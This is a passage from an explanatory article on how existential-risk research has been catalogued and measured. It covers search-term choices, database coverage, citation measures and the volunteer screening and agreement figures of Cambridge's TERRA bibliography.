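# Bibliographies and bibliometric studies of existential-risk research

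## What is being counted, and how

Existential-risk research studies catastrophes that could wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and drastically worse off, along with somewhat smaller ones that would still devastate much of the world. It covers nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence. Its researchers come from philosophy, climate science, biology, public policy and many other fields, and they have few if any journals of their own, so the literature is hard to survey. Since the 2010s, several groups have tried to survey it by compiling reading lists, training software to pick out relevant papers, or counting everything a database search returned. Their totals differ a lot, mostly because they counted different things.

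### The two terms

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines it as a risk where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition is based on classifying risks by scope (a person, a local group or all of humankind) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. An outcome in which humanity survives but is irreversibly crippled also counts. A conventional world war does not count, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

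"Global catastrophic risk" (GCR) is a broader category, of which existential risks are the most severe subset. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the edited volume that made the term prominent, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledged that it "lacks a sharp definition" and used it loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They excluded disasters that kill 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, included those that kill 10 million or cost $10 trillion, and deliberately left the range in between vague.

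Others have since tried to define this more precisely. Sundaram and Mani (2025) collected the competing thresholds in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at the loss of 10% of the world's population. A 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues set it at 25%, plus severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

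Whether an article on the 1918 influenza or a giant volcanic eruption belongs in the collection depends on the compiler's definition, and no definition is generally accepted. Bostrom and Cirkovic include the 1918 influenza among their examples of past global catastrophes, but even the highest estimate of its death toll, 100 million, is only 5.4% of the population at the time by Sundaram and Mani's figures, well below the 10% threshold. The hazards included also vary. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off the 2002 list of sudden extinction scenarios as too unlikely to cause human extinction, but the 2008 book has a chapter on them.

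The field is young. In 2002 Bostrom was surprised by how little systematic work existed. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace a long prehistory, from novels such as Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) to the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons after 1945, and date the unified field to the early 2000s. It expanded after 2009 with the founding of dedicated research centres and alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. More recently, people from disaster studies and environmental science have joined. Because the field's vocabulary is only about two decades old, keyword searches are likely to miss earlier writing on the subject, which goes back about two centuries.

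### Lists, measurements and databases

A bibliography is a list of works that someone has selected on a subject, and it succeeds if readers can find what they need. A bibliometric study measures features of a set of works: how many appeared each year, who wrote them, where the authors work and what they cite. Yang, Lagisz and Nakagawa (2023) stress in *Enriching meta-analyses through scoping review, bibliometrics, and alternative impact metrics* that bibliometrics uses data about publications, not what the publications argue. It can show that forty papers cite the same sources, but not that any of the papers is right.

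Most such studies start from a citation database, a searchable index of publications and their references. Three come up repeatedly. Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, holds over 100 million journal, book and conference records and more than 2 billion cited references, according to Elsevier's *Overview of Scopus Custom Data*. Web of Science, owned by Clarivate, is the other long-established commercial index. OpenAlex is free and open. Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022) presented it in *OpenAlex* as a replacement for the discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph, with 209 million works. By early 2026, OpenAlex (2026) reported 477 million works, 192 million of them newly added from repositories and from DataCite, a registry best known for research datasets. Results from the same search run before and after that addition are not really comparable.

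Choosing an index means trading coverage against data quality. Scopus and Web of Science systematically underrepresent some disciplines and world regions, according to Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024) in *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses*. Working with the OpenAlex team, they concluded that OpenAlex contains what Scopus contains and more, but that its records have problems of accuracy and completeness. The broader coverage is worth having for a field as scattered as existential-risk research, although a paper whose reference list is missing drops out of any analysis that relies on references. Studies that use Scopus or Web of Science are also hard for outsiders to reproduce because the commercial licences forbid sharing the data, according to *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024).

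The count also depends on which parts of a publication the search covers. The librarian Hilda McNae explains in *Which fields are included in a topic search in Web of Science?* that a Web of Science "topic" search covers titles, abstracts (from 1991 onwards), the authors' own keywords and some extra phrases that the database adds. Such a search will miss an article that mentions existential risk only in the body text, which a full-text search will find. When OpenAlex added full-text search for 57 million articles, many keyword searches began to return about 30 times as many results, but full-text searches inevitably pick up passing mentions.

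OpenAlex is also more likely to have the full text of highly cited articles. At launch it had full text for about 32% of articles from before 2000 and about 25% of those from 2000 to 2020, but in some years for more than 70% of articles with over 50 citations. A full-text search therefore covers only the titles and abstracts of many less-cited papers.

Search rules also change over time. According to OpenAlex's *Search* help page, as of November 2026, a search also matches keywords attached to a work, even when the search phrase appears nowhere in its text. The page's example, "antimicrobial resistance", returns 118,920 works from titles and abstracts alone and 241,167 when keywords are included.

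### Four papers and the links between them

The basic measures are easiest to see on a made-up literature of four papers.

| Paper | Year | Authors | Which of the others it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2002 | Okoro | none |
| B | 2008 | Okoro, Lind | A |
| C | 2020 | Lind, Park | A, B |
| D | 2021 | Reyes | A, B |

A citation count is the number of later works that cite a paper. It measures use rather than approval, so a widely criticized paper can have a high count. The count also depends on the database, because citations from reports outside its index aren't included.

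Co-citation measures the similarity of two documents by how many later documents cite both. Bibliographic coupling measures it by how many references the two documents share. Suppose B cites A, and C and D each cite both A and B. Then A and B have a co-citation strength of 2, because C and D both cite them. C and D have a coupling strength of 2, because they share two references, while B and C have a coupling strength of 1, because they share only A. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) gives both measures in matrix form. If $M$ has a row for each citing paper and a column for each cited paper, the entries of $MM^{\top}$ are the coupling strengths and the entries of $M^{\top}M$ are the co-citation strengths.

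Suppose a fifth paper comes out in 2026 and cites both C and D. Their co-citation strength goes from 0 to 1, while their coupling strength stays at 2 because their reference lists are already in print. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) also distinguishes co-citation patterns, which shift as new citations arrive, from coupling, which is fixed.

Co-citation works best for grouping older papers and leaves out recent ones that nobody has cited, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) notes. This omission matters a good deal for a young field, and in the toy example it would exclude half the literature. That is a good reason to prefer coupling for a picture of current work. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used coupling in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, the largest bibliometric review of the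 field. Coupling can also miss important links, however. Paper A cites none of the other papers, so it couples with nothing in this set, even though all the others build on it.

Neither coupling nor co-citation did better in every test. *Multiplex coupling* cites earlier work in which coupling represented the active front of research more accurately than co-citation did. *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications* (2024) tested a different task. It started from a few known papers and measured how well each method found the rest, using published systematic reviews as the answer key. Co-citation beat coupling, and a combination of citation methods beat co-citation alone. These results suggest that coupling is good for sorting a collection of recent papers, but its success there isn't evidence that it would find papers missing from the collection.

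A co-authorship network links researchers who have published together, regardless of what they cite. Here Okoro is linked to Lind, Lind is linked to Park, and Reyes has no links. C and D cite exactly the same work, but their authors have never published together. Such networks help show how many independent groups produced a body of findings. If a few groups produce most of the papers, their shared habits and mistakes can affect the whole literature. Yang and colleagues drew a co-authorship network for studies of how artificial light at night affects animals and found nearly 90 clusters of authors, the largest with 58 people.

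### Precision, recall and the edge of the field

Any collection of publications can include irrelevant ones or miss relevant ones. Each error has its own standard measure. Precision is the share of selected publications that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant publications that are selected.

If four of ten documents are about existential risk, and a search returns five documents, three of them relevant, then precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. A stricter search might return only two documents, both relevant, which raises precision to 100% but lowers recall to 50%. Selecting all ten gives 100% recall and 40% precision.

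With ten documents, anyone can check both precision and recall. In a real database, a researcher can still estimate precision by reading a sample of the search results and seeing how many are irrelevant. Recall is much harder to calculate because it depends on how many relevant publications exist, including those the search missed. Researchers don't have a complete list of these, so they use a substitute, such as the systematic reviews in the retrieval study above, and the recall figure is only as good as that substitute.

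Searching for the field's two phrases, the obvious way to find existential-risk research, misses a great deal of it. The Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, but a search for "existential risk" would not find it because the term appeared almost half a century later. Even a new paper on asteroid orbits, or on how soot from burning cities would affect harvests, can bear directly on the subject without using either phrase. Jehn and colleagues say that the relevant literature is much larger than the literature that uses the terms. A lot of the field's own output is also grey literature, meaning reports, forum posts and other writing published outside journals and academic presses. Sundaram and Mani add shared Google documents to that, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

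Searches for "existential risk" also return work on other subjects, such as "existential risks" to an industry or the existential risk that an illness poses to a patient. "Global catastrophic risk" returns far fewer irrelevant results, because hardly anyone outside the field uses the term. But plenty of people inside the field don't use it either, so the search misses relevant work. Searching for anything about threats to humanity as a whole, whatever terms it uses, brings in what Sundaram and Mani describe as a vast theological and apocalyptic literature.

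No search term avoids this problem, so anyone building a collection has to choose which error to accept. Jehn and colleagues wanted to follow research that directly focuses on these risks, so it was reasonable to search for the phrases, remove the false hits and accept that a lot of relevant work would be left out. The resulting total is a fair measure of how widely the vocabulary has spread, but it greatly limits what can be concluded about how much research bears on human survival. Somebody who wants every study useful for preparing for a volcanic winter needs to search very broadly, then read possibly thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which results belong.

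## Bibliographies compiled by hand

One early argument for more research on human extinction was that so little existed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom found it striking how little academic attention the subject had received compared with less important topics. He illustrated this with a bar chart of results from his August 2012 Scopus searches for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". "Human extinction" has the shortest bar, but the chart gives no exact counts, and its axis stops at 1,000 papers.

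### Testing the dung-beetle comparison

The four phrases in this memorable chart are not equally good at finding papers on their subjects. A search for "human extinction" can easily miss relevant papers, especially if their authors prefer Bostrom's own term, "existential risk", whereas a paper about dung beetles can hardly avoid naming the insect.

Testing the search on works that somebody had already judged relevant gives a rough idea of how much it misses. Seth Baum, who later co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a US think tank, had compiled a list of such works a year earlier. *Bibliography* (Baum, 2011) lists 115 works on global catastrophic risk, and only 13 of their titles contain the phrase "human extinction". Those without it include Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*, Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom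 doesn't say whether the Scopus search covered abstracts as well as titles. If it did, it would have found more of the works than the titles suggest, but still missed many of the books, because Scopus mainly indexes journal articles.

Some of the papers it did find were probably about subjects other than existential risk. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) noted in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, that the phrase "human extinction" also appears in memory research, where "extinction" means the fading of a learned response.

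Bostrom conceded part of this in an endnote, where he wrote that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks. He described scholarly work on existential risk as such, or on human extinction, as rare and gave four examples. This claim is much narrower than the chart suggests, and probably fair for 2012. Baum searched hard for such work and still found only 13 items with the phrase in the title, one of them an article in *The Economist*.

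Pamlin and Armstrong reprinted the chart with a similar caution. They wrote that many more studies deal with single risks, but that those studies often leave out the unlikely outcomes with the highest impact. A paper on pandemic influenza, for example, may not discuss a pandemic that ends civilisation. They concluded that the amount of work on human extinction is hard to assess.

Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* objected on other grounds, arguing that it is wrong-headed to complain about papers on dung beetles and snowboarding, since any topic will attract somebody willing to spend a life on it. That explains why dung-beetle research exists, but Bostrom was complaining about how much of it there is relative to research on existential risk.

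Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, who built the Cambridge bibliography TERRA with volunteers and machine learning, gave the most direct reply to the dung-beetle comparison. In *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), they wrote that the literature on existential risks is large and growing exponentially. By August 2018 their volunteers had marked 2,313 publications as relevant.

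This is good evidence that searching for one phrase finds only a small part of the literature, but it doesn't really refute Bostrom. The team searched for 29 words and phrases, including "doomsday" and "end of the world", but did not run an equally broad search for dung beetles. They also included work on any global catastrophe that might kill roughly 10 million people, which is far short of extinction. Bostrom could still be right that few papers in 2012 dealt with extinction as such, even if thousands dealt with global catastrophe.

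### The Global Challenges Bibliography

Baum was already arguing that the literature wasn't tiny before Bostrom's chart appeared. According to its introductory note, the 2011 list was meant to help researchers find work scattered across disconnected places and to answer the worry that not much had been written. In Baum's experience, people often underestimated how much existed because they didn't know how widely the work was spread.

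Baum's list covers general discussions of global catastrophic risk, including its ethics and methods, and comparisons between several risks. It leaves out studies of a single hazard unless they are clearly relevant to other hazards. It includes book reviews and popular articles, among them three from a series in the online magazine *Slate* on how America might end.

For Pamlin and Armstrong's report, Baum led a review of the literature, and the list grew to 178 entries. It fills an appendix under the name Global Challenges Bibliography and runs up to 2013. The compilers started from works they already knew and followed up the references in them. They then searched Web of Science and Google Scholar for academic work, and Amazon and the New York Public Library for popular writing. They looked for anything that cited the works already found, and for eight keywords:

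- "existential catastrophe"
- "existential risk"
- "global catastrophe"
- "global catastrophic risk"
- "greatest global challenges"
- "human extinction"
- "xrisk"
- "infinite risk"

The last of these phrases reflects the report's own vocabulary, in which a risk has "infinite" impact if it could end civilisation or all human life. The compilers first discarded results that used the phrases in another sense, then kept only works of general interest.

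"Global catastrophe" was the most productive of the eight terms. It returned a relatively large number of works, few of them off topic, and Pamlin and Armstrong found that researchers from many backgrounds use it. "Existential risk" is common among people who study artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies but rare among those who study environmental risks, so a count based on that phrase alone would overstate the field's focus on technology.

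The rise from 115 entries to 178 includes older works, such as Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1981) and the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, so it does not measure growth in the field. The total also exceeds the number of separate works, because the December 2009 issue of the journal *Futures* is listed both as 12 individual articles and as a whole issue.

The list also relies heavily on three people, who account for a fifth of its entries. Bostrom and Bruce Tonn, who publishes mostly in *Futures*, each wrote, co-wrote or edited 13, and Baum wrote or co-wrote 10. These three wrote a lot of general work on the subject, so their share may be accurate. But a compiler who starts from familiar works and follows their references will tend to stay among authors who cite one another, and the appendix doesn't give enough information to tell how much that happened here.

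The entries are listed alphabetically by author, not by hazard. The report's count per hazard comes from a separate exercise, in which the reviewers picked out 40 publications that each surveyed at least three hazards. They had access to 22 of these, and added ten annual risk reports from the World Economic Forum, which they treated as one. They then scanned each text for mentions of 34 possible hazards.

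| Hazard | Surveys that mention it |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 21 |
| Nuclear war | 18 |
| Pandemics | 17 |
| Biodiversity loss | 15 |
| Asteroids, comets and meteors | 14 |
| Nanotechnology | 13 |
| Genetic engineering | 13 |
| Artificial intelligence | 11 |

A passing mention counted as much as a chapter in the scoring, and a general discussion of nuclear weapons counted as a mention of nuclear war. The table is a reasonable guide to which hazards people thought belonged on a list of global threats around 2013, but not to how much research each hazard had received. Nanotechnology ranks above artificial intelligence only because two more surveys mentioned it.

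The compilers didn't try to list the literature on each hazard, which they considered "far too voluminous to catalogue" because it would include a significant portion of all research on climate change, energy, nuclear weapons, infectious disease and biodiversity. By their own account, the 178 entries are a small fraction of the relevant writing. GCRI's *Resources* page describes Baum's original list as "fairly comprehensive", but that can only apply to general works.

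### Other lists, and what still works in 2026

Anyone can still use the Global Challenges Bibliography, because the full list is in the report. It is a good guide to general writing on the subject up to 2013 but doesn't cover later work. GCRI has also published Baum's 2011 version on its website, with a note that the institute is updating it, but it still has only the original 115 entries.

Shackelford and colleagues mention three other collections. One is the "Bibliography of Collapse", hosted on a French website named after *collapsologie*, the study of how societies collapse. Shackelford and colleagues don't give the bibliography's size or explain how its compilers chose the entries.

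The other two are the publication lists of research institutes, which serve a different purpose from a bibliography of the field. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, closed in April 2024, so its list is now at best a finished record of one influential group's work.

GCRI is more likely to have current material. *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists Baum as still its executive director in May 2025. GCRI's *Publications* page lists only the institute's own work, including articles up to 2024 and several marked as forthcoming. It is useful for grey literature that a journal search could miss, such as two working papers from 2018 that model the probability and the impacts of nuclear war. Counting every item as existential-risk research would give too high a total, because the page also includes a review of the film *Snowpiercer* and an opinion piece against widening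 a New Jersey motorway.

Florian Jehn, who was lead author on the 2025 bibliometric review, writes a living literature review on societal collapse and keeps adding to it. Its references range from a 1939 paper on the volcanic destruction of Minoan Crete to studies from 2024, and cover the end of the Bronze Age, famines, the food trade, climate tipping points and nuclear winter. Jehn also describes what the research found, which none of the plain lists does. For someone new to the subject in 2026, this is probably the most useful of the hand-made collections.

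The reference list of Jehn's review would be a poor basis for statistics, however. It contains the works Jehn used in writing the review, including a few technical papers on software for modelling water flows. The review's main subject, societal collapse, also overlaps only partly with existential risk. Many societies have collapsed without endangering humanity as a whole, and some ways for humanity to end would involve no gradual collapse.

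### Selection without a repeatable search

Shackelford and colleagues called the earlier bibliographies useful but objected that they lacked transparent search strategies and clearly stated inclusion criteria. Both are basic requirements for a systematic review, which tries to find all the evidence on a question by a method that other people can check. Without them, a reader who notices that a paper is missing can't tell whether the compiler rejected it or never saw it, and a second compiler can't repeat the search later to find out what has changed.

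The objection fits the institute lists well, although they were never meant to be surveys. It is a little harsh on the Global Challenges Bibliography, which names its keywords and main databases and has a scope rule. Shackelford and colleagues themselves considered it the most systematically collected bibliography they knew of. However, it doesn't give enough detail for someone to repeat the work. The appendix omits the search dates, the number of results and the rejected items, and the "general interest" test is loose enough that two careful people could easily disagree on what passes.

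They also advised people to use it alongside TERRA, mainly because Scopus covers so few books and popular works, and they gave *Our Final Century* as an example. This gap matters more in existential-risk research than it would in chemistry, because several of the works that shaped the early field were books.

An expert can also recognise a relevant work that has none of the expected keywords in its title. The Global Challenges Bibliography includes the Russell–Einstein manifesto, a 2006 article in *Science* about an Arctic seed bank, and the 2009 papers on planetary boundaries, which propose limits to how far humanity can safely alter the Earth's environment. A keyword search broad enough to find all of these would also return a great deal of unrelated biology and environmental science.

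Experts can also judge which publications are important. To qualify for Pamlin and Armstrong's shorter list of highlights, a publication had to be historically significant, influential, at the state of the art, or about at least two global challenges. Citation counts can help them judge influence, but someone has to read a work to know whether it introduced an idea first or is now the best explanation of it.

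A hand-made list can improve a database search. The TERRA team started with the bibliography's keywords, checked which of its entries their Scopus search had missed, and added phrases to catch them unless no phrase seemed specific enough. This gave them a partial test of the search's recall. The test was biased because the bibliography favours general works and authors the compilers already knew. A search that finds every entry on the list could still miss most of the research on a particular hazard.

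## TERRA: how volunteers screened ten thousand publications

The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA) used a fixed database search and a crowd of volunteers instead of an expert compiler. The volunteers read titles and abstracts and voted on which publications belonged in the bibliography. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge ran the first searches in 2017. Several people often assessed the same publication, so the results provide a rare measure of how much readers disagree about what counts as existential-risk research.

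### The search

TERRA's first search used the keywords of the Global Challenges Bibliography, and the team then added phrases to catch entries that search had missed. Some of these phrases seem to have come from individual titles. The bibliography in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* lists "Global collapse — Fact or fiction?", "Risking the world's end" and "Doom soon?", and "global collapse", "world's end" and "doom" all became search terms. It also lists a journal feature called "Critical Perspectives on Historical Collapse", which may explain why the team searched for "historical collapse", an odd phrase for a survey of threats to humanity's future. Shackelford and colleagues don't explain which entries prompted which phrases, so this is a guess. If it is right, recovering the old bibliography was an even weaker test of the search, because searching for a phrase taken from a title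 will always find that title.

The finished search matches 29 terms in titles, abstracts and keywords. It also matches eight of them in reference lists, so it can return a paper that uses none of the terms itself but cites, for example, Jason Matheny's article "Reducing the risk of human extinction".

| Group | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Also searched in reference lists | "existential risk", "catastrophic risk", "x-risk", "xrisk", "infinite risk", "existential catastrophe", "global catastrophe", "human extinction" |
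| Other threats | "existential threat", "global disaster", "catastrophic harm" |
| Survival and extinction | "human survival", "survival of human", "survival of the human", "survival of humanity", "survival of civilization", "extinction of human", "extinction of the human" |
| Collapse and endings | "collapse of civilization", "end of civilization", "global collapse", "catastrophic collapse", "historical collapse", "end of the world", "world ending", "world's end" |
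| Doom | "doom", "doomsday", "apocalypse" |

Several of these terms have other common uses. The search for the older bibliography used "global catastrophic risk", and shortening that to "catastrophic risk" brings in research on insurance. "Survival of human" caused more trouble, because laboratory scientists write about the survival of human cells and organs. In *Concept Mapping for CSER's "TERRA" Project*, Haselwimmer (2020) found a block of 1,050 articles on cell biology, medicine and cancer among the search results. No more than one reviewer had marked any of them as relevant.

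The team searched only Scopus because it was the only database they could query automatically, which the monthly updates required. CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* mentions plans to add others, such as Web of Science, but all the results below come from Scopus, which has thin coverage of books and popular writing.

TERRA also kept the older bibliography's focus on general work. CSER planned separate searches for each hazard but left them out of this one, partly because the literature on single hazards is large and partly to make hazards easier to compare. CSER also says on its methods page that a catalogue too big for people to read would be of limited use. As a result, a study of a single hazard comes up only if it contains one of the 29 terms or cites something that contains one of the eight.

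### The rules for inclusion

Volunteers followed written rules. A risk counted as catastrophic if it would kill roughly 10 million people or more, the top of the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left vague. It counted as existential if it would cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be permanent, but under TERRA's rules a collapse counted whether or not civilisation could recover.

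A publication had to deal explicitly with the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe, though it did not have to use the field's vocabulary. A paper estimating the chance of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone qualified, but a paper on the geological traces of a past impact did not. Work on climate change had to be about catastrophic climate change, and work on disaster management had to be about a global disaster. Volunteers were also warned about papers that mention in passing that something is essential to human survival and then discuss something else.

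Relevant publications had to do at least one of five things:

- discuss existential or global catastrophic risk as such
- assess the probability or impact of such a risk
- discuss a strategy for managing it, such as food reserves for a catastrophe that destroys crops
- compare several such risks
- discuss relevant philosophy, such as the value of the future lives that preventing extinction would save

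TERRA includes only publications that explicitly discuss catastrophe, so it can leave out research needed to understand one. For example, estimates of future impacts depend partly on geological evidence of past impacts, but a study of that evidence may not discuss catastrophe explicitly.

The rules also excluded publications about artistic, fictional or religious works. A search for "apocalypse" and "end of the world" needs a rule like this, but TERRA's is stricter than the standard used for the older bibliography. That bibliography includes Daniel Grausam's *On Endings: American Postmodern Fiction and the Cold War* and Maria Manuel Lisboa's book on the apocalypse in Western culture, and a volunteer following TERRA's rules would probably reject both.

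For each relevant publication, volunteers also tagged the hazards it discussed. CSER had divided existential risks into 15 categories by cause, but used only ten as tags:

- climate change
- ecosystem failure
- war or terrorism
- artificial intelligence
- biotechnology
- other science or technology
- system failure, such as the loss of the electricity grid or food supply chains
- biological disaster, meaning natural pandemics
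- cosmic disaster
- geological disaster

The five without tags were toxic pollution, permanent totalitarianism, alien intelligence, the shutdown of a simulated universe, and changes in behaviour such as people deciding not to have children. Nuclear war has no tag of its own and goes under war or terrorism. Biological weapons also go there, although an engineered pathogen could just as easily belong under biotechnology. These choices affect any later count of papers per hazard.

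### Ten thousand abstracts

Anyone could take part, and CSER advertised the project on Facebook, Twitter and its own website, and at a conference in Cambridge in April 2018. It offered co-authorship of the resulting paper to everyone who assessed at least 500 publications by the end of August. Nineteen people reached that number, eight of them from CSER, so this group alone made at least 9,500 assessments.

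The website showed each participant titles and abstracts in random order. If volunteers had picked their own papers, they would probably have started with familiar authors and subjects. From November 2017, however, the team also sent participants a monthly email with recent publications that TERRA's software predicted to be relevant, and asked them to assess those too. Newer publications therefore tended to get more readers.

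By 31 August 2018, the database held 12,635 publications, and 51 people had screened 10,001 of them (79%). The bibliography included every publication that at least one screener had judged relevant, 2,313 in total.

At least two people had screened 5,961 of the publications. Of these, 1,722 had at least one "relevant" vote, including 1,094 with only one and 628 with two or more.

| Support for the entry | Publications | Share of the 2,313 |
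|---|---|---|
| Only one person assessed it, and judged it relevant | 591 | 26% |
| One person judged it relevant, and everyone else who assessed it disagreed | 1,094 | 47% |
| At least two people judged it relevant | 628 | 27% |

Nearly half of the bibliography therefore consists of publications that one person accepted and at least one other rejected. The total of 2,313 is a reasonable upper estimate of the relevant work among the publications screened, but anyone describing the field's size should probably quote the 628 as well.

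The team asked participants to skip a publication if they were uncertain about its relevance, but to lean towards including it if they were ambivalent. According to CSER's *Key concepts*, a later guide to the centre's methods, participants were sometimes too permissive, especially at first, because they didn't want to exclude something that others might find relevant. CSER has since clarified the rules and removed some of the false positives by hand. Haselwimmer also found several articles that a single reviewer had wrongly marked as relevant.

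A single reader can also wrongly reject relevant work. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which one person screening abstracts missed 13% of the relevant studies on average, while two people missed 3%. In TERRA, 3,449 publications had each been rejected by a single reader. If these readers missed relevant work at the same rate as in the trial, and the 591 publications they accepted were all relevant, they wrongly rejected about 90. The number is probably lower because TERRA told its readers to be inclusive, and even 90 is small next to the 1,094 disputed entries.

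Shackelford and colleagues ranked publications in the downloadable list by the number of "relevant" votes minus the number of "irrelevant" ones. This moves disputed entries down, but it also favours recent papers, which had more readers and so could collect more votes. An older paper with one vote in favour and none against ranks below a newer one with five in favour and two against. The team suggested that users could re-sort the list by the average vote instead.

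### How far the volunteers agreed

The team calculated an agreement score for each of the 5,961 publications with two or more readers. The score was 100% if everyone gave the same answer and 50% if they split evenly between "relevant" and "irrelevant". The average was 87%, but it was only 56% for the 1,722 publications that at least one person had called relevant.

The higher figure comes mostly from easy rejections. Everyone who read the other 4,239 publications rejected them, so each of those scored 100%. Averaging them with the 1,722 that averaged 56% gives 87%. This problem is familiar in medical testing. When positive results are rare, agreement on the negative ones dominates the overall figure, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. They also describe measures that, unlike TERRA's score, correct for chance agreement.

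Two people labeling publications at random could match TERRA's average agreement of 87%. If each called 15% of the publications relevant, which is about the rate for TERRA publications with a single reader, they would both reject about 72%, both accept about 2%, and split on the rest. Counting each split as 50% agreement brings their average to about 87%.

The volunteers did, however, share some idea of what belonged. Two people choosing at random would both accept only about 130 of the 5,961 publications, whereas 628 received at least two "relevant" votes. Some of the 628 had three or more readers, which made a second vote more likely, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The 628 are much better evidence of a shared idea than the 87%.

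The 56% is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain how uneven splits were scored. The score is probably the share of readers on the larger side, so a two-to-one split scores 67%. If so, the average of 56% is close to the lowest possible score, which is 50%.

This reading doesn't fit the other figures very well, though. If every score is at least 50%, an average of 56% leaves room for only about 200 publications that all their readers accepted. About 400 of the 628 publications with two or more "relevant" votes would then also need at least one vote against them. The score may instead have been the share of readers who said "relevant", in which case a paper that one reader in three accepted would score 33%, and 56% would be well above the minimum. The practical result is similar on either reading. Shackelford and colleagues report that for each person who called a publication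 relevant, roughly one other called it irrelevant.

### Why some hazards drew more agreement

Volunteers agreed most about publications on biotechnology, at 74%. Agreement was also significantly above the 56% average for publications on artificial intelligence, climate change, biological disasters and cosmic disasters, but not for those on war or terrorism, ecosystem failure, geological disasters, system failure and other technologies.

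Shackelford and colleagues offer three explanations. Some hazards may be more central to how people define the field, in which case, they warn, researchers should take care not to marginalise the others. The hazards that stand out may also be bigger risks. Or the pattern may come from who volunteered, since the participants were not a random sample of existential-risk researchers.

The third explanation is hard to dismiss. CSER recruited largely through its own channels and supplied eight of the 19 most active participants. People who already worked together could easily have shared a view, uncommon elsewhere, of which papers on biotechnology or artificial intelligence counted. The paper does not report a comparison between the votes of CSER staff and those of outsiders, which would be needed to test this.

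The second explanation seems the weakest. Nuclear war is surely among the larger risks, and it falls under war or terrorism, which drew no more agreement than average. Ambiguous language may explain that result better, since TERRA's search for "existential threat" probably returned plenty of work on threats to particular states. It is hard to tell from an abstract whether a war that could destroy one country would also be a global catastrophe, while a paper on engineered pandemics leaves less doubt.

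Sample size could matter too, because a category with few publications needs a bigger difference from the average to reach statistical significance. The lack of a significant result for geological disasters, for example, doesn't show that people found those papers harder to judge.

### The growth curve

For each year from 1978 to 2017, Shackelford and colleagues plotted how many publications the search had found and how many of these publications volunteers had marked as relevant. The relevant totals are too low because volunteers had not yet screened a fifth of the database, but they screened in random order, so the trend is a fair estimate.

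They describe the number of publications found as growing exponentially. The trend line they fitted is a quadratic, however:

$$y = 0.393332x^2 - 1555.64x + 1{,}538{,}163$$

Here $x$ is the calendar year and $y$ is the number of publications. Exponential growth means increasing by the same percentage every year. On this curve, the yearly increase gets larger in absolute terms but falls as a percentage, from about 8% around 2000 to about 5% in 2017, when the curve reaches a little over 600 publications. The paper doesn't report an exponential curve for comparison. Its figures support the claim that the number of search results rose at an increasing pace, but not that it rose exponentially.

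The number of publications marked as relevant also rose, but more slowly, so their share of the results shrank. Shackelford and colleagues found this surprising and worrying, because people now have to read more abstracts to find each relevant paper. The shrinking share doesn't mean that interest in existential risk was falling, since it also depends on how fast unrelated research using the same words grew. The cancer papers that "survival of human" brought in show how much unrelated research there was. The team did not break down the false hits by search term and year, which would show whether a few bad phrases caused the decline.

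They also report that publications rose rapidly after 2000 and fell rapidly after 2010, which they again call surprising but do not explain. The fall is hard to reconcile with their claim of exponential growth, and neither of their trend lines can show it, since both rise throughout the period.

It also conflicts with the later review by Jehn and colleagues, who found that the literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023 and wrote that TERRA's dataset mirrors this trend. TERRA kept adding new work after the 2018 figures, so both descriptions could be right if the number of relevant publications fell for a few years after 2010 and then recovered. But the monthly emails could explain part of any recovery. They brought newer papers more readers, which made it more likely that a paper would get the single "relevant" vote it needed to enter the bibliography.

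## TERRA: the classifier, the concept map and later use

By late August 2018, TERRA's volunteers still had about a fifth of the database to read, and new search results arrived every month. To help decide which of these were worth reading, Shackelford and colleagues trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, on abstracts that volunteers had already judged. The network makes recommendations, but people still decide what enters the bibliography.

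### How the classifier works

The team first set aside publications without abstracts. They split the rest at random, using 80% to train the network and 20% to test its predictions on abstracts it had not seen.

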